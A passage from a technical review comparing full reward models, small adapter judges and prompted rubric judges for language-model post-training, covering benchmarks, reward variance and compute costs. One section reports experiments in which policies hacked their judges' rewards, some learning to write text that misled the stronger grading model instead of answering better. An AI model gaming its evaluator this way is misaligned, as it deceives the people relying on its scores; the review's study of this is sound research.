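Without training, the 4B backbone averaged 57.0 over eleven test sets. Training raised this to 68.1 under the same instructions. Because the backbone and the procedure stayed the same, the 11-point gain can be credited to training. The stronger model averaged 71.7, and the best 32B judge in the comparison averaged 65.8.

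Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. Average accuracy rose by another point, but the rubrics became less like those written by experts. On instruction-following prompts, a combined measure of how many criteria they shared with the expert rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1. Some rubrics replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with generic qualities like accuracy. Rewarding correct verdicts can therefore make a judge slightly more accurate while making its rubric a worse description of the task.

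### What DeepSeek and Zhipu report using

Some large developers now use trained judges of this kind. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, the company no longer uses scalar reward models in post-training. Rules and test cases score the tasks that a program can easily check. For everything else, DeepSeek prepares prompts with rubrics, and a generative reward model grades the policy's outputs.

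DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the V4 policy both to answer and to judge answers, and reports that this takes only a small but varied set of human annotations. Because one network does both, it may miss errors when judging that it cannot recognise when answering. The two V4 models support the case for rubrics and trained judgment, but they are not evidence for small judges or adapters, because they have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

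Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models in the reward described in *GLM-5* (2026). Rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. Zhipu found generative reward models harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Its earlier report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes a similar mix of rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques.

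The two companies disagree about whether a separate reward model is still worth training. Their choices show that both approaches are good enough for a major release, but not how either company's model would have turned out with the other's method.

### Agnihotri and Pandey's adapter judge

DeepSeek's judge is enormous. The boldest claim for a small one comes from Agnihotri and Pandey (2025), in *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges*. Their abstract describes a frozen 7B model that follows instructions, with a rubric of one line and a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The adapter affects 0.8% of the model's parameters, or about 56 million. The rubric is in JSON, a text format that programs can read. A rubric of this kind might be:

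`{"task": "choose the better answer", "criteria": ["correct", "safe", "helpful"], "output": "A or B"}`

Agnihotri and Pandey report these results:

- The judge reached 96.2% on the first RewardBench, ahead of specialised reward models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.
- Six worked examples in the prompt added about 2 points, which was most of what examples could add.
- The adapter closed the remaining gap, mainly on safety and on the harder chat questions.
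- A 7B policy trained with PPO on the judge's scores got 92% of the answers right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best 70B model trained with DPO got 61.8%.

The researchers conclude that the judge can completely replace the much larger reward models developers had been using. They also compared its explanations with human ones.

An accuracy of 96.2% would be exceptional, because it is higher than the RewardBench score of every model that Wu and colleagues list, some of which appear here.

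| Reward function | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Number | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Number | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| J1 70B | Text | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, reasoning only when unsure | Text | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1 32B | Text | 91.4 | 79.1 | – |
| J1 8B | Text | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |

The best judge of similar size that writes its verdicts scored 92.0 with all its weights trained. It would be surprising if an adapter beat it by 4 points, since adapters have at best roughly matched full training in controlled comparisons. RewardBench scores also poorly predict performance on harder tests. For example, the 70B model at the top of the table scores 14 points below the Fast-Slow judge on RM-Bench.

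The adapter probably accounts for most of the judge's improvement in accuracy. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, an untrained Llama 3.1 8B judge reached 79.3% on the same benchmark. If the 7B model started at about that level, the six examples would have raised it to roughly 81%, and the adapter would have added the other 15 points.

The method is said to remove the offline phase, in which the developer trains a reward function on preferences before training the policy. That is true for a judge given only a rubric and six examples. But an adapter has to learn from labelled answers before PPO can use its scores, so the developer still has to collect preferences, train on them and test the result before starting on the policy. Training an adapter takes less memory than training a full reward model and may need fewer labels, so the version that scored 96.2% shortens the offline phase but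 doesn't remove it.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Each problem has one numerical answer, which a program can check, so the judge had no part in the final marking. A policy that had learned only to get high scores from the judge would have done badly. Training against this judge evidently left the policy good at arithmetic.

How much the judge contributed depends on how well the policy did before training. *DeepSeek-V4* lists GSM8K scores of 90.8% to 92.6% for three pretrained models before any reinforcement learning, though they are far larger than 7B. Compared with those scores, 61.8% is low for a 70B model. The two models being compared also differ in size, training method and probably starting model, so the 30-point gap between them can't be credited to the judge.

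A better comparison would be a second policy that started from the same weights and was trained using rewards from a program that checks the final number. If the two policies did equally well, the judge would be a good substitute for the program on school mathematics, but developers already have the program. They need a judge for questions like the one about the father with dementia, which GSM8K doesn't include.

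### The four premises

Agnihotri and Pandey say that their judge is cheap, transparent and easy to adjust, and others make similar claims for rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in which a judge scores answers against a checklist for each question, presents the method as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give interpretability and control as two of the three main reasons for using rubrics. The general argument that a prompt plus a small adapter should replace a full reward model has four premises:

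1. A judge that ranks a fixed set of answers as accurately as a full reward model gives the policy an equally good training signal.
2. Training the reward model is the main cost that a developer could save.
3. A written rationale shows why an answer got its score.
4. Editing the rubric changes the reward in the way the editor intended.

The premise about accuracy is needed because a judge that is cheap and easy to read could still train a worse policy. The other three premises are the reasons to switch. All four must be true of the same judge, so it would not be enough to show that an untrained judge is easy to edit and that a trained one is accurate. The judge's rationales and editable rubric depend on the prompt, while its accuracy may depend mostly on the adapter.

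The case for relying on accuracy is that a policy learns only from the scores. If two reward functions rank its answers in the same order, best-of-N picks the same answer with either, and PPO and GRPO push the policy in broadly the same direction. A benchmark with varied questions estimates how often a reward function ranks answers correctly. At equal accuracy, the judge might even be the better choice. A policy in training keeps producing inputs unlike those the reward function was trained on, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong judges that reason cope better with such inputs than classical reward models do.

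Agnihotri and Pandey call reward-model training the bottleneck of RLHF. A full reward model can have 70 billion weights to update, and it needs a large set of labels. Annotators spent about nine months on Skywork-Reward-V2. The developer may have to repeat much of this work whenever the policy starts writing in new ways or the desired behaviour changes. An adapter needs far less memory to train, and one backbone can serve many adapters. If the judge also takes no more compute to run than the reward model it replaces, the developer keeps almost all of the savings from training.

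The argument for rationales is strongest when the judge writes its reasons before its verdict. The model then computes the verdict from a text that includes those reasons, so they can affect the result in a way that an explanation added afterwards cannot. A rubric with a separate score for each criterion makes the connection exact. Shan and Shao write the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s_k(x,y)$$

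Here $s_k$ is the answer's score on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The RM-R1 judge's rubric for the sickle-cell question gave accuracy a weight of 0.4, comprehensiveness 0.3, clarity 0.2 and helpfulness 0.1. An answer that scored 9, 6, 8 and 7 on these would get 7.7, and the developer could see that it lost the most points for incompleteness. A scalar head would give only the 7.7. After reading a hundred such breakdowns, the developer might also notice, before the policy learns to pad its answers, that the judge keeps rewarding length.

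The most attractive part of the argument may be that rubrics are easy to edit. A developer can rewrite a sentence of the rubric and the judge will apply it to the next answer, whereas changing what a full reward model rewards normally requires collecting new comparisons and training again. Jayarao and colleagues' detailed rubric, for example, raised an untrained 4B judge's safety score by 11 points. A rubric can also settle a question on which people disagree. The developer could add a rule that advice about the father with dementia should describe both approaches and the reasons for each, without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

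## Whether benchmark accuracy carries over into training

The case for a small judge assumes that a policy learns equally well from any two reward functions with the same benchmark accuracy. Prompted judges now match the best fully trained reward models on RewardBench 2, so it matters whether this assumption holds. RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-N sampling fairly well, but for reinforcement learning they mostly help to rule out bad reward functions.

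### The designs side by side

The table shows five leading entries in the ranking that Malik and colleagues published in 2025.

| Reward function | Design | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Full reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 2.5 72B | Trained judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
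| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Full reward model | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

LMUnit, from the company Contextual AI, grades answers against short written tests. None of the leading entries is labeled as an adapter, so the ranking provides little evidence about adapters.

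The averages combine very uneven results. Gemini beat the Skywork model by 12 points on Math but lost to it by 18 points on Focus. It may have done better on Math because it could work out a solution before grading. The most relevant category scores therefore depend on what is being trained, and would differ between a mathematics tutor and a writing assistant.

By June 2026 prompted judges had closed the gap. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer judges with the same Skywork model, which scored 84.1. Qwen3.5 27B, an open model that the researchers only prompted, scored 81.1. They then gave it a written evaluation procedure and a store of rubrics, checklists and checking programs. The judge opens the items it needs for each question, notes its evidence on each criterion and then decides. This raised its score to 85.0, and adding material prepared for each question raised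 it to 86.0. When the researchers instead pasted the general resources straight into the prompt, the score fell to 77.7. Pasting in the question-specific material as well raised it to 84.6.

Two other prompted judges look about as strong as the Skywork model. Without the Ties category, the Skywork model averages 84.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 86.8 with the guides of Yue and colleagues, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 84.0 in Lail and Markham's tests. The guides also help trained judges, and one guide raised the score of Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter rubric judge, by 13 points.

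A high place in this ranking does not even guarantee a high place on another static test. IF-RewardBench measures how well a reward function ranks answers by whether they follow instructions, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. In the Skill-RM comparison, the Qwen3.5 judge scored 0.411 on its own and 0.524 with the evaluation procedure. The two models at the top of the 2025 table, Skywork 8B and LMUnit, scored 0.133 and 0.081, which is not far from guessing. If there were no ties, 0.133 would mean ordering 57% of pairs correctly, and 0.411 would mean 71%. Precise instruction following was also the weakest domain for Skywork and LMUnit on RewardBench 2, but it counts for only a sixth of the average.

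### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling is the use closest to the benchmark, since the reward function only has to pick one answer from a fixed set. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. The researchers then graded the answer that each reward model scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its chosen answers was 0.87.

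That is a strong relationship, though two features of the test favour a high correlation. The 113 models ranged from very bad to very good, and a wide range makes any correlation larger. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. When they tried stronger ones, so many of the 16 answers were correct that a good reward model could do little better than a poor one.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found a case where the benchmark was misleading. Two trained judges, Skywork-Critic 8B and 70B, differ by only about 4 points on the first RewardBench, but the 70B judge was much better at choosing among ten answers from the same model. One of the ten was the greedy answer, which the model writes by taking the likeliest token at every step. On a scale where 0 means no better than always taking the greedy answer and 1 means always finding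 the best of the ten, the 8B judge scored 0.039 and the 70B judge 0.177.

The researchers suggest that the source of the answers explains much of the difference. RewardBench often pairs answers from two different models, so a judge can sometimes pick the better one by its style. Ten answers from one model look much more alike, so the judge has to notice which of them contains the mistake. A policy in training also produces groups of similar answers, so a judge's difficulty in telling them apart matters in training too.

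The statistic a developer uses to check a judge can hide the same problem. Many developers correlate the judge's scores with reference scores over a large collection of answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But when the judge chose the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. If random choices had an average quality of 0.60 and perfect choices 0.80, this judge's choices would average 0.64.

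The correlation was misleading because most of the variation lay between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones, and the judge could tell these prompts apart. That does not help with best-of-N or GRPO, which only compare answers to the same prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.27.

Ties made things worse. The judge could use 101 different scores but used only about 20, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. In a separate test with 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the judge to compare the two answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and direct comparison did not always help when the judge had to choose among four answers, but the judge could clearly detect differences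 that its scores did not show.

RewardBench only compares answers to the same prompt, which avoids the confusion between prompts. This is probably part of why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N performance so well.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Reinforcement learning places greater demands on a reward function because the policy changes in response to the scores. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

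| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, data that matched the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu backbone, only Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

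Low scores on RewardBench 2 identified the bad reward models, but above about 50, a higher score did not predict a better policy. The nine reward models in the first row differ by 19 points on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet one of them left the policy's performance almost unchanged. Their backbone and the policy both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but Meta and the Allen Institute had trained the two separately after that. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The gap remained when they repeated these runs with a smaller KL coefficient. Training the reward model on different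 prompts from the policy's also hurt performance, though less.

The results don't show why lineage matters. In the best-of-N test, the Llama-based reward models chose well among 16 answers from the same model that PPO starts from. The problem therefore probably arises during PPO, either from how it uses the gaps between scores or from the new answers the policy discovers, neither of which a static benchmark tests.

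If lineage matters this much, even an excellent judge may not work well for every policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model and train it on their own backbone. Developers can easily do this with an adapter, but they can't do it with a commercial prompted judge. However, all 17 reward models had scalar heads, and nobody has shown that a judge that writes its verdicts needs the same lineage as the policy.

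For the flat results in the first row, the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run. If a policy improved for a while and then started to exploit its reward model, the table would show only the improvement. These runs are therefore good evidence of how much a policy can improve with a reward model, but weaker evidence of what happens if training continues.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

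In an earlier experiment with human judges, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine reward models that did well on the first RewardBench. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model ranked highest became the "chosen" answer and a lower-ranked one became the "rejected" answer. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

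Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with an Arena score of 1216. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, slightly below Llama's score of 1178 before this training. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. InternLM2's 7B reward model also produced a better policy than its 20B version. The differences are modest, since the best policy's 44-point lead over the worst means winning about 56% of votes between them.

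Frick and colleagues then looked for measures that would have predicted the votes better. Accuracy on a large set of human preferences from the same website worked best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's results on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the outcome slightly better than its average result did, which makes sense if a policy can exploit any weak spot. But they compared many measures on only nine reward models, so the best correlation would probably be lower on nine new ones.

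The negative result for RewardBench also comes from a narrow range of models. Its scores could separate good reward models from bad ones and still fail to order the top nine. DPO used the reward models only once, to label answers from the starting model, so none of the nine was tested against a policy that was learning to raise the scores that model gave.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, which affect both PPO and GRPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the reward variance, which measures how much the scores for one prompt vary over the answers that the policy is likely to write:

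$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt $x$.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often, and two reward functions score them as follows.

| | Worst answer | Third best | Second best | Best answer | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
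|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Reward function B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 0.085 |

Reward function A ranks the answers perfectly, while B swaps the middle two. For best-of-N, A is at least as good as B on any set of answers. But the best answer scores only 0.015 above the average under A and 0.4 above it under B, so training with B pushes the policy towards that answer about 27 times as hard. This can happen even if both functions use the whole range from 0 to 1. A might give 0 to gibberish and 1 to brilliant answers that the policy cannot yet write, which leaves almost no room between the scores of the answers the policy does write.

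Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. B's variance is 680 times A's, so the minimum time under A is about nine times as long. A perfectly accurate reward function can therefore train a policy more slowly than a flawed one, and the delay grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

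They tested this with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, some mostly the policy's own answers and others mostly answers by other models. They also built a reward function that ranked every answer as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. All the reward functions had the same overall scale.

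| Reward function | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained half on each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| The true standard itself | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

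The squeezed reward function improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models even worked better than the true standard. Over the first pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's real improvement, while both kinds of accuracy had a negative correlation. This was partly because the researchers included a perfectly accurate function that they had built to train the policy poorly. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

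Accuracy became more important as training continued. Less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and some began to make the policy worse. A public reward model built on Gemma 2B had low accuracy but the highest reward variance for every policy the researchers tried. Training against it raised its scores the most, but the policies did not improve to match.

The table also shows a problem with choosing a reward model by benchmark, since a benchmark consists of other models' answers. Of the three trained reward models, the one trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues also found that the best of four public reward models changed from one policy to another, so no single ranking could have been right for every policy.

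Prompted judges often produce ties, which are the extreme case. If a judge gives all four answers the same rating, the variance is zero, but RewardBench 2 still awards a quarter of a point. Many versions of GRPO divide each group's scores by their standard deviation, which would make A's small gaps as large as B's. But this can't separate answers with identical scores, and it magnifies small errors as well as small real differences.

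### Accurate judges and reward hacking

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the accuracy premise. The researchers treated grades from gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the true standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 grades, trained policies on the smaller judges' scores, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers. Because gpt-oss-120b set the standard at every stage, a policy's failure could not come from a change in the standard.

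The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 graded answers. Some gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (distillation), then trained to grade with a reward that fell with the square of their error. For example, a grade that was off by 3 received a reward of 0.89 instead of 1.

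The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Before training, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 41.7. With a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each question, it scored 60.9. Training raised the score to 87.8, and the rubric then added only two points. On this static test, training also almost closed the gap between judges with and without reasoning.

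Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained with GRPO on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly all of them received close to the maximum grade from their own judge, but the grades from gpt-oss-120b were very different.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
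| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Rise, then collapse |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rise to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rise to a high level |

Every judge without reasoning led to reward hacking, whatever its size. Larger judges delayed it, which let the policy improve first, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The policies trained with the distilled 4B and 8B judges earned their high grades by learning to write text that misled gpt-oss-120b itself, not by giving better answers.

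Agreement did not predict any of these results. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it collapsed. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement and had opposite effects on the policy's grades, because one had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and the other only from its grades. An 8B judge distilled from reasoning of about 43 tokens per answer led to more severe hacking than one that used about 200, and neither did as well as the judge that used almost 1,000. Longer reasoning also takes more computing power.

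These results are directly relevant to the proposal for a prompt plus a small adapter. A judge that reads a short rubric and names a verdict resembles the rubric judge in the second row, which agreed with its standard almost as well as a judge could. This comparison is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not test adapters or scalar heads. Developers can also stop training before a policy collapses, and most try to, but they would need some other measure of quality to know when to stop, because the judge's scores keep rising.

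Policies improved very little when the reasoning judge was a Qwen3 model that had not been trained to judge. Training on pairwise verdicts did not change the overall pattern. An 8B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of pairs, but the policy trained with it still hacked the reward.

### One rubric, five judges

Liu and colleagues trained their policies for a long time on general prompts. *Judging the Judges*, the October 2026 study of rubric rewards, covers narrower subjects and tests how much the choice of judge matters when the rubric stays the same. The study trained a Qwen3 4B policy on medical questions with five judges in turn. For each question, every judge read the same rubric and returned one grade.

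The policies scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, depending on the judge used in training. The untrained policy scored 0.257, so training with the worst judge added about 0.04, and using the best judge instead added about 0.04 more. On hard science questions, the scores ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. The outcome of training with a written rubric therefore depends heavily on which model applies it. The researchers did not measure the judges' accuracy on static benchmarks, so they could not test whether the more accurate judges produced better policies.

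Some of the differences came from length. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. Liu and colleagues used this model as the true standard in their experiments, so even a judge that strong can make a policy's answers too long. A length penalty made the answers of a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini about half as long and slightly raised its score.

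Using two judges did not help when the researchers simply averaged their grades. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the policy scored 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers stopped the policy from learning from the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges clearly disagreed, such as an 8 from one and a 5 from the other. The best combination of judges reached 0.364, but it included GPT-4o-mini, which also graded all the HealthBench answers, and this may have raised the score slightly. On the science questions, where no judge did the final marking, the best combination led the best single judge by only 0.6 points.

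Training the policy (not the judge) through a LoRA adapter also limited the length of its answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the answers were less than half as long and scored almost the same.

### What a static score can establish

A very low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward function. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the three reward models that scored 42 or less produced the worst policies relative to their lineage, and one did serious damage. A high score is also useful evidence for best-of-N, especially if the benchmark's prompts resemble the real ones and the answers come from a single model.

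In PPO and GRPO, equally accurate reward models don't always give equally good training signals. Reward models 19 points apart in accuracy trained equally good policies, and judges less than a point apart had opposite effects. The 96.2% that Agnihotri and Pandey report for their judge would show that it can tell better answers from worse ones on the first RewardBench, but not how its scores spread over a particular policy's answers or how long they stay reliable once the policy is learning from them.

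A developer can cheaply get a more relevant accuracy figure than a public benchmark provides by having people label a few hundred pairs of the policy's own answers. Scoring the same answers with the judge also shows how often it produces ties. Resistance to hacking is harder to measure without a training run, and the run needs a check independent of the training judge. A second language model may not be enough, since the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment misled gpt-oss-120b even though it was the stronger model.

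None of these experiments compared a full reward model, an adapter and a prompted judge of equal accuracy by training the same policy with each, which would be the fairest test of whether one can replace another. Until someone runs that test, the existing results are a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, for full reward models as much as for small judges.

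## What each design costs to train and to run

Adapters reduce the computing resources needed to train a reward function, but this training may not be the bottleneck Agnihotri and Pandey describe. Where researchers have published figures, training the policy usually takes much more compute than training its judge. Running a judge that writes out its reasoning can also take more compute than training it did.

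### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter backbone

Developers usually train language models in mixed precision, with most numbers in 16 bits, and use an optimiser called Adam. For every weight being trained, the GPUs then hold about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which says how to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients

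A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes.

| Design | Frozen weights | Trained weights and optimiser | Total for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward model | – | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Adapter with 0.8% as many weights | 16 GB | 1 GB | 17 GB |
| Prompted judge | – | – | None |

All three need about 16 GB to run, unless the prompted judge is a commercial model on someone else's hardware.

On this count an adapter needs 13% as much memory as full training, whereas Sidahmed and colleagues measured 43% to 74%. Much of the difference probably comes from activations, the intermediate results that the GPU keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients. The gradient for an adapter in the lowest layer passes through all the frozen layers above it, so the GPU still has to keep most of the activations. If activations take 60 GB in both cases, full training needs 188 GB and the adapter needs 77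 GB, or 41% as much. The adapter would then fit on one 80 GB GPU, while full training would need three.

### Training the judge and training the policy

Training a judge takes a modest amount of computing. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training judges to give numeric grades, lists 100 GPU-hours for a 7B judge and 500 for a 32B one. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

Liu and colleagues report the hardware and running times for their reward-hacking experiment. The GPU-hours below are calculated from those figures and can be used to compare a reasoning judge with a policy trained on its scores.

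| Stage | A100 GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge learns to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 8 | 20–30 | 160–240 |
| Judge trains by reinforcement learning | 32 | 20–40 | 640–1,280 |
| Policy trains for 1,200 steps | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |
| Judge grades the policy's answers during those steps | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |

Training the judge took 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, or 9% to 17% of the total. Running it for a single policy took at least two and a half times as many. The researchers also reused each judge for several policies, so training accounts for an even smaller share of the overall compute. The table does not include labeling the training data with gpt-oss-120b.

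Policy training takes a lot of compute even when calculating the reward takes almost none. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models trained partly on rewards that a program can check. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, computing the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. All the reinforcement learning together used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the earlier training. In the second stage, the 8B model spent 81% of its time writing answers, and replacing a full reward model with an adapter would not reduce that time.

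### Why written judgments take so long

A scalar reward model reads the prompt and the answer in one forward pass, and the GPU can process all the tokens in parallel. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens needs another pass for each one, because each token depends on the ones before it. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, explains that memory bandwidth is the main limit on generation speed because the GPU repeatedly reloads the model's weights.

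A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token. To produce a scalar score, an 8B model that reads 1,500 tokens uses 24 trillion operations. Writing a 1,000-token judgment adds 16 trillion, which brings the total to 1.7 times that of the scalar score. However, the GPU must load the 16 GB of weights about a thousand times to write the judgment, compared with once for the score.

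Two measurements of how much reasoning adds to a judge's work seem to conflict, partly because one counts arithmetic and the other counts time. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning gained Qwen3 4B 10 points with 1.82 times the arithmetic, whereas seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points with 8.16 times. Wu and colleagues found that their 8B judge took 0.12 seconds to name a winner and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, about 230 times as long. They timed one case at a time. A server that judges many answers together loads the weights once for the whole batch, so the ratio during policy training should be well below 230, though probably still far above 1.82.

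*PAIR* (2026) estimates that a prompted judge would need about 107 GPU-hours to produce the 770,000 rewards in a typical 500-step run. The small probe that the paper proposes would need 2.5 minutes because it reuses hidden states already in memory. An ordinary scalar reward model falls between the two because it has to run its own backbone.

The delay also depends on how developers arrange the work. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds gpt-oss-120b as a judge to the training of a search agent. Training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge and 11.7 hours on five with it. The paper reports the 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%.

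A checklist multiplies the number of judge calls when each criterion is checked separately. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) did this with 64 prompts, eight answers to each and an average of 11.5 criteria, so every training step needed 5,888 calls. Judging took 60 seconds per step, writing the answers took 40 and updating the policy took 15. Judging each answer as soon as it was finished would cut the step from 115 seconds to 75.

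A faster judge cut the judging time to 18 seconds, but the resulting policy scored 48.9 on a medical benchmark instead of 56.4. The paper calls this a slight loss, although it is more than a fifth of the 33 points gained through training. The difference was hard to foresee from the developers' check of both judges against 940 criteria labelled by experts, because the two agreed with the experts almost equally well (0.74 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

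Pairwise judging takes still more computation, because a group of $n$ answers contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. That makes 120 comparisons for 16 answers and 2,016 for 64. With groups of eight, Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with one that graded answers singly, so they kept those experiments small. Comparing each answer only with a fixed set of anchors avoids this growth, and Wang and colleagues found in the RRC experiments that 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit. For a group of 64, eight anchors cut the comparisons from 2,016 to 512.

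### When a trained reward model becomes cheaper

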